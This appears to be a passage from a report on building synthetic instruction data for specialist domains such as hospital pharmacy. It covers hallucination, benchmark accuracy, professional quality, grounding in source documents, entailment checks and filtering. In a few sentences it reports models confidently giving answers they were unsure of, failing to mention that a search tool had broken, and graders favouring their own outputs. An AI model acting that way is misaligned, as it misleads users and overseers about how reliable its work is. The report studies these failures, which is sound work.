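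It may also be easier to check an answer than to write one. Kalai and colleagues link the two tasks in their proof by using the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, on a hypothetical test that is half true statements and half random errors. For a calibrated model, and questions with many more wrong answers than right ones, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. If such a model missorts 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of the statements it writes will be wrong.

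So a model could catch some of its own mistakes by reviewing its answers, a step that the basic pipeline lacks. But the errors in that imaginary test are random, while a model's own errors are ones it found probable, so they should be harder for it to reject. If the model never learned a fact, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. For example, a model that never saw Kalai's birthday has no basis for rejecting 3 July.

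### Reasoning, search and current models

Current models can also reason at length before they answer, which removes some kinds of error almost entirely. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. The model processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word first and reliably counts one. Reasoning, or running a few lines of code, would also prevent most of the wrong averages in the Alpaca data, but reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

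Even the best models have large gaps in the facts they can recall from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The questions are deliberately hard, and this version dropped those that had become too easy, so accuracy on everyday questions would be higher.

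Models differ more in how they handle questions they can't answer. The benchmark's net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and scored 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, even though it answered fewer questions correctly. Its published scores work out to about 59% right and 5% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the rest.

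Excluding partial answers and refusals, about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with roughly a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's. If a developer lets the generator decline questions and drops the ones it declines, Gemini 4 Carbon would produce more accurate data, even though it is the less knowledgeable model. A prompt that demanded an answer would remove that advantage.

Newer models are not always more careful. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test based on conversations users flagged for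 such errors.

Search changes the argument more than reasoning does, because the generator then consults a source. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for models of late 2025:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

These are separate tests, so the differences don't measure exactly how much search adds. Claude may also have scored low from memory partly because it declined to answer some questions, since Epoch AI found that the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of its questions. But search seems to help most where memory is weakest, and it narrows the gap between the best and worst of the three models from 46 points to 11. Even with search, the best model failed about one question in six.

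The search tool also has to work. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. If a search service failed without warning in a pipeline that makes thousands of calls, the model could fill part of the dataset with answers from memory that look like researched ones.

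The original argument no longer applies well to widely published facts if the generator is current and has working search. It still applies to questions whose answers are hard to find online. For example, the hospital pharmacy's own rules on who may approve an unusual dose are probably in an internal document, so the generator could not have learned them in training or find them online.

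## Professional quality as distinct from factual correctness

A model can get every fact right and still write answers that no pharmacist would give. Zhang and Yang may have had this in mind when they complained about "professionalism" as well as accuracy, but they used the word once and neither defined nor measured it. The only answers they compare are about the location of their employer's headquarters, which tests only factual correctness. ChatGPT answered Hangzhou, and their model correctly answered Beijing.

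### What a professional answer adds to a true one

Suppose a patient asks the pharmacy's assistant: "I take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and since yesterday I've had a sore throat and mouth ulcers. What can I do?" The training data contain this invented answer: "Viruses cause most sore throats, which usually clear up within a week. Paracetamol and cold drinks can ease the pain. Mouth ulcers are a common side effect of methotrexate, and folic acid makes them less likely."

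Every sentence is true, but a pharmacist would reject the answer. Methotrexate can stop the bone marrow from making enough white blood cells, and a sore throat with mouth ulcers can be an early sign of this. The patient needs urgent medical advice and probably a blood test that day.

A pharmacist would put the blood test first and the cold drinks last. They would also warn the patient not to buy ibuprofen without asking, because it can raise the level of methotrexate in the blood. They would refer the patient to a doctor, who can order the test and decide about the next dose.

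Professional quality also depends on current guidelines, which can change while a statement stays true. Low-dose aspirin slightly lowers the risk of a first heart attack. But since 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force has advised people aged 60 and over not to start taking it for that purpose, because it also causes bleeding.

The right answer varies by jurisdiction too. Many American doctors prescribe 1 mg of folic acid a day with methotrexate, while British doctors usually prescribe 5 mg once a week, so a British hospital would not want the American dose in its data. California allows two years to sue over a personal injury, but that fact doesn't help a client in England, where the usual limit is three years.

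### Why fluent answers pass

The methotrexate answer has a calm, orderly style that makes it look complete, so a reader may not notice what it leaves out.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that style can hide even plain factual errors. Alpaca and similar models had convinced many people that small open models could nearly match ChatGPT. The researchers tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset was mostly conversations users had posted online, and its largest version had 150 million tokens.

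About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The students had certainly picked up ChatGPT's manner:

| | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
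| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Training did not give the student models ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the student's explanation of how one machine-learning method improves on another had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT's did, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the content completely inaccurate.

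Training on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test worked much better, raising the same model's score from 20% to 27%. Answer format probably explains part of both changes, because the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and training on conversations teaches a model to write long ones. The model may therefore have lost less knowledge from the conversations, and gained less from the short questions, than the score changes imply.

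Most of the crowd workers lacked the expertise or time to notice the errors. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends. Missing cautions should be even harder for a layperson to notice.

Student models have changed most since then. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better pretrained models would help more than additional imitation data, and developers have since built far better ones. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a current student that already has most of its teacher's knowledge. But the same pattern appeared more recently in Hosen's study-abroad model, which became more like its teacher and less accurate.

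### Scoring answers against experts' criteria

Researchers now measure professional quality mainly by asking practitioners to write down what a good answer must contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its health conversations, and each conversation has its own set. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on situations the physicians had listed, so the human expertise is mainly in the criteria.

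Each criterion carries points, and a model grader decides which ones an answer meets. An invented scheme for the methotrexate question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer above? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to contact a doctor the same day about a blood test | 10 | No |
| Explains that the symptoms can mean too few white blood cells | 6 | No |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor before taking the next dose | 5 | No |
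| Makes no false statements | 5 | Yes |
| Suggests suitable pain relief | 2 | Yes |

The answer is entirely true but earns only 7 of the 28 points, or 25%.

The quality of a scheme like this depends on the experts' choice of criteria, which depends on where they work. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. The paper's own benchmark has 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria fitted to Chinese practice. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of them gets no credit, so a model can't get a good average from answers that are mostly inadequate.

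HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for the model of that name, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them.

*InclusionMed* (2026) breaks down scores on the same test by the kind of expertise each case requires. These are six of the ten models it compares, with the median for all ten:

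| Model | Medical understanding | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 59.9 | 73.2 | 53.5 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 48.8 | 27.6 |
| Median of ten | 60.5 | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

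All ten models did best on patient communication. This may be because models learn a professional's manner more easily than a professional's judgement, although the communication cases may also have been easier.

Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within a point of one another on medical understanding, but on safety and ethics DeepSeek scores less than half as high as the other two. Some of the groups of cases may be small, so a gap of a few points means little, but this gap is about 30 points. A developer who chose a generator by its medical knowledge would treat the three models as equals.

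### Comparing whole pieces of work

Experts can also judge an answer as a whole. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from the real work of people in 44 occupations, including law, finance and nursing. These people had an average of 14 years' experience. On average, a task took an expert about seven hours.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 38.8% for the earlier GPT-5.

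A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, so Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3% of all ratings, were given for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

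### How far graders and experts agree

Expert time is expensive, so most of these tests use a model as the grader. Model graders have general weaknesses, and professional quality adds another difficulty because experts often disagree about it.

| Test | Measure | Model grader and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement on which work is better | 66% | 71% |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.43 |

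The second row comes from *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), which reports results on 121 medical tasks. For the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

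The GDPval percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because a grader that picked each winner by coin toss would score 50%. A verdict counts as 1 if the model won, 0 if the human won and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts *H* and *A* is 1 − |*H* − *A*|, averaged over the comparisons. The model grader scores 16 points above chance and the experts score 21 above it, so the grader's improvement over chance is about three quarters of a second expert's.

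The GPT-5-based grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. A developer who uses the same model to write and grade answers has the same problem.

A grader that agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other is good enough to rank models over hundreds of cases. It is less suitable for approving a single answer about methotrexate because, like a single pharmacist, it might miss something that another pharmacist would catch.

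### Practitioner review of generated data

The most direct evidence would come from practitioners who read a sample of a generated training set and counted the answers they would refuse to use. None of the medical, legal or financial training sets discussed here has such a count. A language model judged Hosen's study-abroad answers, and one of the researchers checked the medical examples from DS²-Instruct.

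Developers often create specialist data without practitioners, as Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025) did in *AQuilt*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write examples from existing documents, including legal ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored some of these examples from 1 to 5, the model learned to imitate the scores, and the researchers usually dropped examples that scored 2 or less. GPT-4o also rated 1,000 unfiltered examples for each of three tasks. The legal translation examples averaged 3.58, on a scale where 2 meets the basic requirement. These ratings do not measure how many of the translations a lawyer would accept.

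The tests of the student model had a similar gap. Training on the data raised Llama 3 (8B)'s average score over five tasks from 35.75 to 46.68, which is further evidence that narrow training can work well. But about two thirds of the gain came from a single reading test, whose training data came from the test's own documents. On legal essay questions, the ROUGE-L score rose from 15.37 to 19.65, but a student could raise that score by learning legal phrasing while still citing a repealed statute.

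GDPval provides the closest figure to a practitioner's rejection rate, although its tasks are much longer than most training examples. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons with human work, and experts rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse. Roughly 18% of all its work was therefore unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was catastrophic. At that rate, a set of 10,000 examples would contain nearly 200 catastrophic ones. The experts did not rate the human work on this scale, so the human rate is unknown.

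### Can generated answers be better than an expert's?

A developer who rejects generated data has to get answers elsewhere, usually from people hired to write them. If leading models now write better answers than those people do, generated answers could be the more professional choice.

There is good evidence that leading models match or outperform professionals on some tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench in April 2025. With models from September 2024, doctors could still improve the responses by editing them, and doctors writing without a model scored lowest. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% on GDPval is stronger evidence because GDPval compares models with experts in each occupation. Many hired annotators have far less experience than those experts, so a leading model probably outperforms them by a wider margin.

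The physicians' low scores may be partly due to the marking scheme, which has many criteria and so favours long answers. A doctor who gives the right advice in four sentences will miss points for leaving out things they would normally say only if asked. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

OpenAI limits its claim about GPT-5.2 to "well-specified" work. GDPval's prompts supply the background and reference files. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Most questions generated for training data supply even less context than the shortened prompts. GDPval also leaves out tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, which is how hospital staff learn much of their local practice.

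Progress has also been uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". But two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on only 31% of its attempts at a test based on professional documents. On an adapted version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap equivalent to losing about 56% of direct comparisons. It also took about half as many steps per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

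Even where models write the better first draft, an expert can add something by reviewing it. In GDPval, the expert's time cost about $361 for doing a task and about $86 for judging a model's attempt. If a developer generates answers until the reviewer accepts one, the expected review cost per accepted answer is $86 divided by the acceptance rate, and running the model adds a small amount. The review cost is about $222 at GPT-5's acceptance rate (86/0.388) and about $121 at GPT-5.2's (86/0.709). The latter is about a third of the cost of having the expert write the answer.

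This calculation assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for hard questions. If the generator doesn't connect methotrexate with a sore throat, its next ten answers may all leave out the blood test, in which case the pharmacist will have to write the answer.

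## Writing questions and answers from source documents

A hospital pharmacy already has documents that contain much of the information its assistant needs, such as dosing guides, patient leaflets and its own rules on unusual doses. It can give the generator one document at a time and ask for questions and answers about it. Zhang and Yang proposed this method, called grounding, as a remedy for both unspecified domains and inaccurate answers. The pharmacy sets the domain by choosing the documents, and can narrow it to a single rare medicine. The generator doesn't have to answer from memory, as it does with keyword and syllabus methods, and a pharmacist can check each answer against the page it came from.

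The student model has no access to the documents, so it has to memorize the facts in the questions and answers it trains on. The alternative is to let the assistant look up documents when a user asks something, but Zhang and Yang point out that this requires a search system and a model that can judge whether to rely on the results.

### The three stages of Self-QA

The generator receives a text and a prompt to write ten questions that are as diverse as possible. The questions can test factual knowledge or understanding of the content. The generator must assume that there is no article to refer to, and avoid words such as "this" and "these". Web pages and books only need cleaning before they are used. For tables, a program turns each entry into text by filling in a template or by joining each value to its column name.

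**Writing the answers.** The generator then receives the same text again with one of the questions. The prompt asks for a thorough answer that keeps the key information unchanged and doesn't mention "the above article". Zhang and Yang call this stage reading comprehension and describe it with a formula:

P(*A* | *K*, *Q*) = ∏ⱼ P(*A*ⱼ | *A*₁ … *A*ⱼ₋₁, *K*, *Q*)

The generator chooses each token of an answer based on the source text, the question and the answer so far. Self-Instruct doesn't use a source text. Adding one makes answers that agree with it more likely, but the generator can still produce answers that don't.

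A developer can combine these two stages into one call to the generator. Zhang and Yang warn that the output may then exceed the length limit and that the answers may be less detailed and less accurate.

The generator sometimes wrote "this" in questions and "based on the above content" in answers, despite rules against both. Some of its output was also in a format that the program couldn't read. Fixed filtering rules remove these items or repair their format.

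### The evidence for the "correctness guarantee"

Zhang and Yang illustrate the method with a short record about their employer, which they call DXM. The record gives the company's founding date, former name and headquarters in the Haidian District of Beijing. The generator wrote one question about the founding date and one about the headquarters, and answered both correctly.

They then trained BLOOM-7B, an open model, on generated data from several domains. This is the model that gave the right city when asked "Where is DXM?", while ChatGPT, a much stronger model, did not. The result shows a benefit of grounding, since BLOOM-7B learned the fact and could use it when the question was worded slightly differently.

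The comparison covers only one question about one fact. The paper shows this comparison and two generated pairs, but reports no error rate for the generated answers and no test score for the student. This evidence gives very little support for the tick in the "correctness guarantee" column.

The filter doesn't guarantee correct answers either, because it checks only their wording. If the generator had misstated the record and written "The headquarters of DXM is located in Hangzhou, China," the sentence would still pass, because it has the right format and none of the banned phrases. Zhang and Yang acknowledge that errors in the source data can carry over to the student model, and they advise developers to supply accurate sources. Self-QA has no step that checks whether the source is accurate or whether the generator has represented it correctly.

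### Keeping the human text as the answer

A developer can prevent some misreadings by using the source text as the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, did this with 502,000 passages from English web pages. They first trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer. Given a passage on descaling kettles, such a model might write "How do I remove limescale from my kettle?"

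A second model, trained on the same examples to answer questions, rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a better model on the highest-rated pairs and used it to rate all the pairs again. After this second rating, 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total, were in the top group.

The student kept improving as the researchers added more top-rated pairs, but training on unselected pairs did not improve it, however many they used. Their 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 71.8% for a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from a human-annotated collection.

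People wrote all the answers, so the generator can't add false statements to them. Any mistakes the writers made remain, though, and the generated instruction may not fit the passage. The five-point rating covers general quality and doesn't involve looking anything up. The win rates measure GPT-4's preferences, so they are weak evidence of accuracy.

### Grounding at a larger scale

Later systems use far more documents, but they differ in how much of each example comes from the document:

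| Method | Instruction | Answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-QA | Written from the text | Written from the text | Not reported |
| Instruction backtranslation | Written from the text | The human text itself | 41,821 pairs |
| SynthQuestions | Written from the text | No grounding step described | 1 million instructions |
| FineInstructions | A real user's query, adapted to the text | At least 80% copied from the text | Over 1 billion pairs |
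| SYNTH | Written from the text | Written from the text | Almost 80 billion tokens |

**SynthQuestions.** *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used documents mainly to get more realistic and demanding instructions. For each web page, a Llama 3 model invents a person who might read it and a reason they might need help, then writes their request. For example, given a summary of research on thyroid samples, it invented a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic test.

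The documents improved the instructions. A student trained on 100,000 of these examples scored 15.6 on a chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and 58.3% on grade-school mathematics. The best scores for students trained on instructions written without documents were 10.9 and 45.3%, even though a larger Llama model wrote those instructions. Much of the gain in mathematics came from documents about mathematics and code; without them, the student scored 50.3%.

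SynthQuestions does much less to make the answers correct. The paper describes no step in which a model writes the answer from the document, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the dataset for hallucination. A pharmacy that used this method would get questions about its own medicines, but the model could still answer them from what it learned in training instead of from the pharmacy's documents.

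FineInstructions, by Patel and colleagues, bases its questions on queries that people wrote and its answers on source documents. It turns each query into a template by replacing the specific details with blanks. For example, a request for free apps that convert one file format to another becomes a template with blanks for the two formats. A search program matches each document with templates that could be filled in and answered from its text. A small model then fills in the blanks and picks out the passage that answers the question.

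This model may reword the passage slightly or add an opening phrase, but at least 80% of the answer must come directly from the document. The model marks where an excerpt begins and ends, and a program copies the text in between. Patel and colleagues did this to save computing power, but it also prevents the model from misquoting a dose in the copied text. About 5% of the model's training examples taught it to return nothing when the template and document don't fit, an option Self-Instruct's generator didn't have. Finally, a judge model rates each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or 5 remain.

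Copying doesn't eliminate every error. The generator still writes up to a fifth of the answer, and an exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out an important exception in the next sentence.

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. The model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0% on MixEval, which combines questions from several academic tests. The model trained on the original documents scored 24.0%, and one trained on an older set of generated questions and answers scored 27.1%. These scores suggest that the format helps a student model learn, but they don't measure how many of the billion answers are correct.

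**SYNTH.** *It's All Training*, from September 2026, describes the most complete use of grounding. Its dataset, SYNTH, comes mostly from Wikipedia's "vital articles", about 50,000 articles that volunteer editors consider important. One model writes about 100 queries for each section of text. Another model answers each query using that section and a closely related paragraph. A fifth of the queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the student model doesn't learn to answer everything.

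The researchers tested whether students trained on SYNTH state facts accurately. They picked 500 subjects from the source articles and asked each model "What do you know about" the subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each response into single facts and compared them with the article. Precision is the number of supported facts divided by the number that the article either supports or contradicts:

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled by the article | Precision |
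|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH-trained, 0.6 billion parameters | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| SYNTH-trained, 13 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |

The larger SYNTH-trained model matched OLMoE's precision after training on about 1% as many tokens. The share of supported facts is a less fair comparison, because the facts were checked against the articles SYNTH came from. True statements that OLMoE had learned from other sources counted as unsettled.

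On 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles, the larger SYNTH-trained model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%. When it did answer, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE declined 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. So the SYNTH-trained model's accuracy mostly depends on which articles it trained on, as expected if grounding works by supplying facts.

But this test checks the student's facts against Wikipedia, so it doesn't show whether the generated answers match the paragraphs that the generator read. About 10% of the larger student's facts contradicted the article, and the test can't show which of these errors the student learned from faulty answers and which it made on its own.

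The evidence on choosing a domain is more direct. The researchers generated more data from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text, mostly technical standards, and continued training the 0.6-billion-parameter model on that data. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

### Faithful, true and useful without the source

Developers can easily confuse three properties of a grounded example. The answer is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and true if it matches the facts. The example is useful without the source if the question makes sense to someone who, like the student, has never seen the text.

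Suppose the pharmacy's 2021 handbook lets the chief pharmacist approve unusual doses. The 2026 edition requires the approval of two pharmacists, except in an emergency. The generator could then produce these three faulty examples:

| Problem | Question | Answer | Faithful? | True? | Useful without the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated source (2021) | Who can approve an unusual dose at our hospital? | The chief pharmacist. | Yes | No | Yes |
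| Misread source (2026) | When does an unusual dose at our hospital need two pharmacists' approval? | Always. | No | No | Yes |
| Question that needs the text (2026) | Who has to approve it? | Two pharmacists, except in an emergency. | Yes | Yes | No |

**Outdated and mistaken sources.** Even widely read sources contain errors. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia against the rest of it. They confirmed by hand that 23 of the facts (3.3%) were contradicted elsewhere. The true rate is probably higher, since their search program can miss contradictions. When two statements directly contradict each other, at least one must be false, though not always the sampled one. The researchers name outdated information as one cause of the contradictions.

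In one of their examples, a Wikipedia table says François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1492, the year he was born. He actually received the title in 1515. A generator given only this table would have to state the wrong date to be faithful to its source. It could give the right date only by ignoring the table and using what it learned in training. Because SYNTH has about 100 queries for each section, a single wrong sentence could affect many training examples.

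A generator can also misread a text without making anything up. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) distinguishes statements that are more general than the source, statements that distort its meaning (for instance, by dropping a condition), and statements with no basis in it. In the paper's audit of facts that GPT-5 had extracted from 25 articles, the source fully supported 91.7% of the elements among the successful fact checks. The rest were too general or slightly distorted, and none was invented.

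GPT-5 worked under tight constraints in that study and did not write free-form answers, so the rate may not apply to instruction data. But the same pattern is plausible for other strong generators. An omitted exception is also harder to notice than an invented rule, because most of the sentence matches the source.

**Questions that need the text.** Self-QA's ban on "this" and "these" excludes only the most obvious questions that depend on the source text. Patel and colleagues found that earlier methods produced questions such as "What club does Helen like?", which contains no banned word but makes no sense unless the reader knows who Helen is. *pdfQA* (2026), which describes a set of questions about PDF documents, reports that a filter rejected a question about the number of employees "according to the Employees table", probably because the document could have several such tables. In total,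 pdfQA's quality filters removed 20.4% of the generated pairs.

One of Zhu and colleagues' examples has a similar fault. The source is a cleaning company's advertisement that breaks off just before listing what the basic package includes. The generated instruction is to explain how to create a customized package, taking the basic one into account, and to provide a cost-benefit analysis of the result. Even someone with the advertisement could not do this properly.

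A developer can test whether a question depends on its source document by hiding the document. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, has a model read only the question and its answer options and judge whether an expert would need additional context. This is a more direct test than checking the question against a list of banned words.

A question can make sense on its own but not resemble what users ask. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepThink* that questions generated from documents in the manner of Self-QA differ markedly in style from real users' questions. On the advertising platform they studied, users usually started with a brief question and then asked for more detail about points in the assistant's answers. The researchers addressed this by including 15 real questions as examples in the generator's prompt. FineInstructions avoids much of the problem by starting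 from real queries.

### How an entailment check works

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. In the standard check, a model receives a piece of evidence and a statement, and chooses one of three labels: the evidence supports the statement, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, the 2026 handbook refutes the claim that an unusual dose always needs two pharmacists, but doesn't contain enough information to decide whether the pharmacists must also sign the patient's notes.

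For a whole answer, the checker works claim by claim. *WinSyn* (2026), which describes a way to test question-answering systems for businesses, sets out the steps. A model breaks the answer into claims, searches the source for evidence on each, and marks the claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is

(supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) / all claims

Suppose the pharmacy's generator writes: "Two pharmacists must normally approve an unusual dose. In an emergency, one is enough. They must record the decision in the patient's notes." The handbook supports the first claim. It partially supports the second, because it makes an exception for emergencies but doesn't state what applies instead. It doesn't mention the third. The score is (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5.

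An average like this can hide a serious error in a long answer, since an answer with nine supported claims and one invented dose still scores 0.9. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge summaries, uses a stricter rule for single sentences. A sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and the checker should reject it when in doubt. *K2-V2* (2025) uses a similar rule for generated question-answer pairs, where a judge model gives a pair a point only if the passage fully supports both the question and the answer.

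An entailment check against the source tests only whether an answer is faithful to that source, and the *WinSyn* instructions state that the score does not measure factual correctness. Of the pharmacy's three faulty examples, the check should catch the misread rule. It would pass the outdated answer, because the 2021 handbook supports that answer. It would also pass "Who has to approve it?", because the checker has the source text, which shows what "it" refers to.

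Even when checking only for faithfulness, a model can misread the text too. *ScIRGen* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generated about 61,000 questions and answers from descriptions of geoscience datasets and related papers, and measured how much such checks help by comparing several automatic filters with human judgments of whether the answers were valid. Without a filter, 86% of the answers were valid, so about one in seven failed even though the generator had a source.

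Their own filter doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It compares how probable a model finds the answer *a* with and without the document *d*:

Δ = P(*a* | *q*, *d*) − P(*a* | *q*)

The filter keeps the answer to the question *q* if Δ is above zero. If the model assigns an answer a probability of 0.02 from the question alone and 0.60 with the document, the document evidently supports that answer. An outdated document would support an outdated answer in the same way, so this filter has the same limitation as an entailment check. It may also reject a correct answer that the model already assigns a high probability without the document, since the document can then raise that probability only slightly.

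| Filter | Valid answers among those kept | Share of all valid answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 49% |
| Change in probability | 95% | 71% |

At these rates, filtering 1,000 generated answers with GPT-4 would keep about 421 valid answers and 52 invalid ones. Filtering by the change in probability would keep about 611 valid and 32 invalid. GPT-4 was a poor filter here because it discarded half the valid answers and made the remaining data only slightly more accurate. Both these GPT models are now old, and a current model would probably do better.

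An entailment check can also help determine whether a statement is true if the developer runs it against other sources. Semnani and colleagues search all of Wikipedia for evidence that refutes a statement, which is harder because the contradiction could be on any page. Their best automatic system scored 75.1 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Such a search can reveal that two pages disagree about when a duke received his title, but someone still has to consult the original records to learn which is right.

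## Filtering out wrong answers

The pharmacy can check an answer against its handbook only if the handbook covers the question. When there is no source, the developer needs another way to find the wrong answers. Filters test different things, so different mistakes get past them:

| What the filter tests | How it works | Wrong answers it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fixed rules check length, wording and layout. | Any false statement in a normal format |
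| A grader's opinion | A language model scores the answer. | Mistakes that the grader also believes |
| Agreement | The generator answers several times, and a program keeps what recurs. | Mistakes that the generator makes most of the time |
| An outside check | A program runs the code or compares the answer with a trusted key. | Mistakes that the tests or the key don't cover |

Rules about form take almost no effort to apply and remove a lot of bad data, but false answers can pass all of them, as many did in Hosen's study-abroad data.

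### AlpaGasus and the accuracy score

Volunteers had begun to clean the Alpaca data by hand. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of the 52,002 answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT received the instruction, the input and the answer, but no source or reference answer to check the answer against. It had to write the score before the explanation, so it couldn't work through a problem first.

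The program kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, just under 18% of the total. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these, using Alpaca's training settings. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

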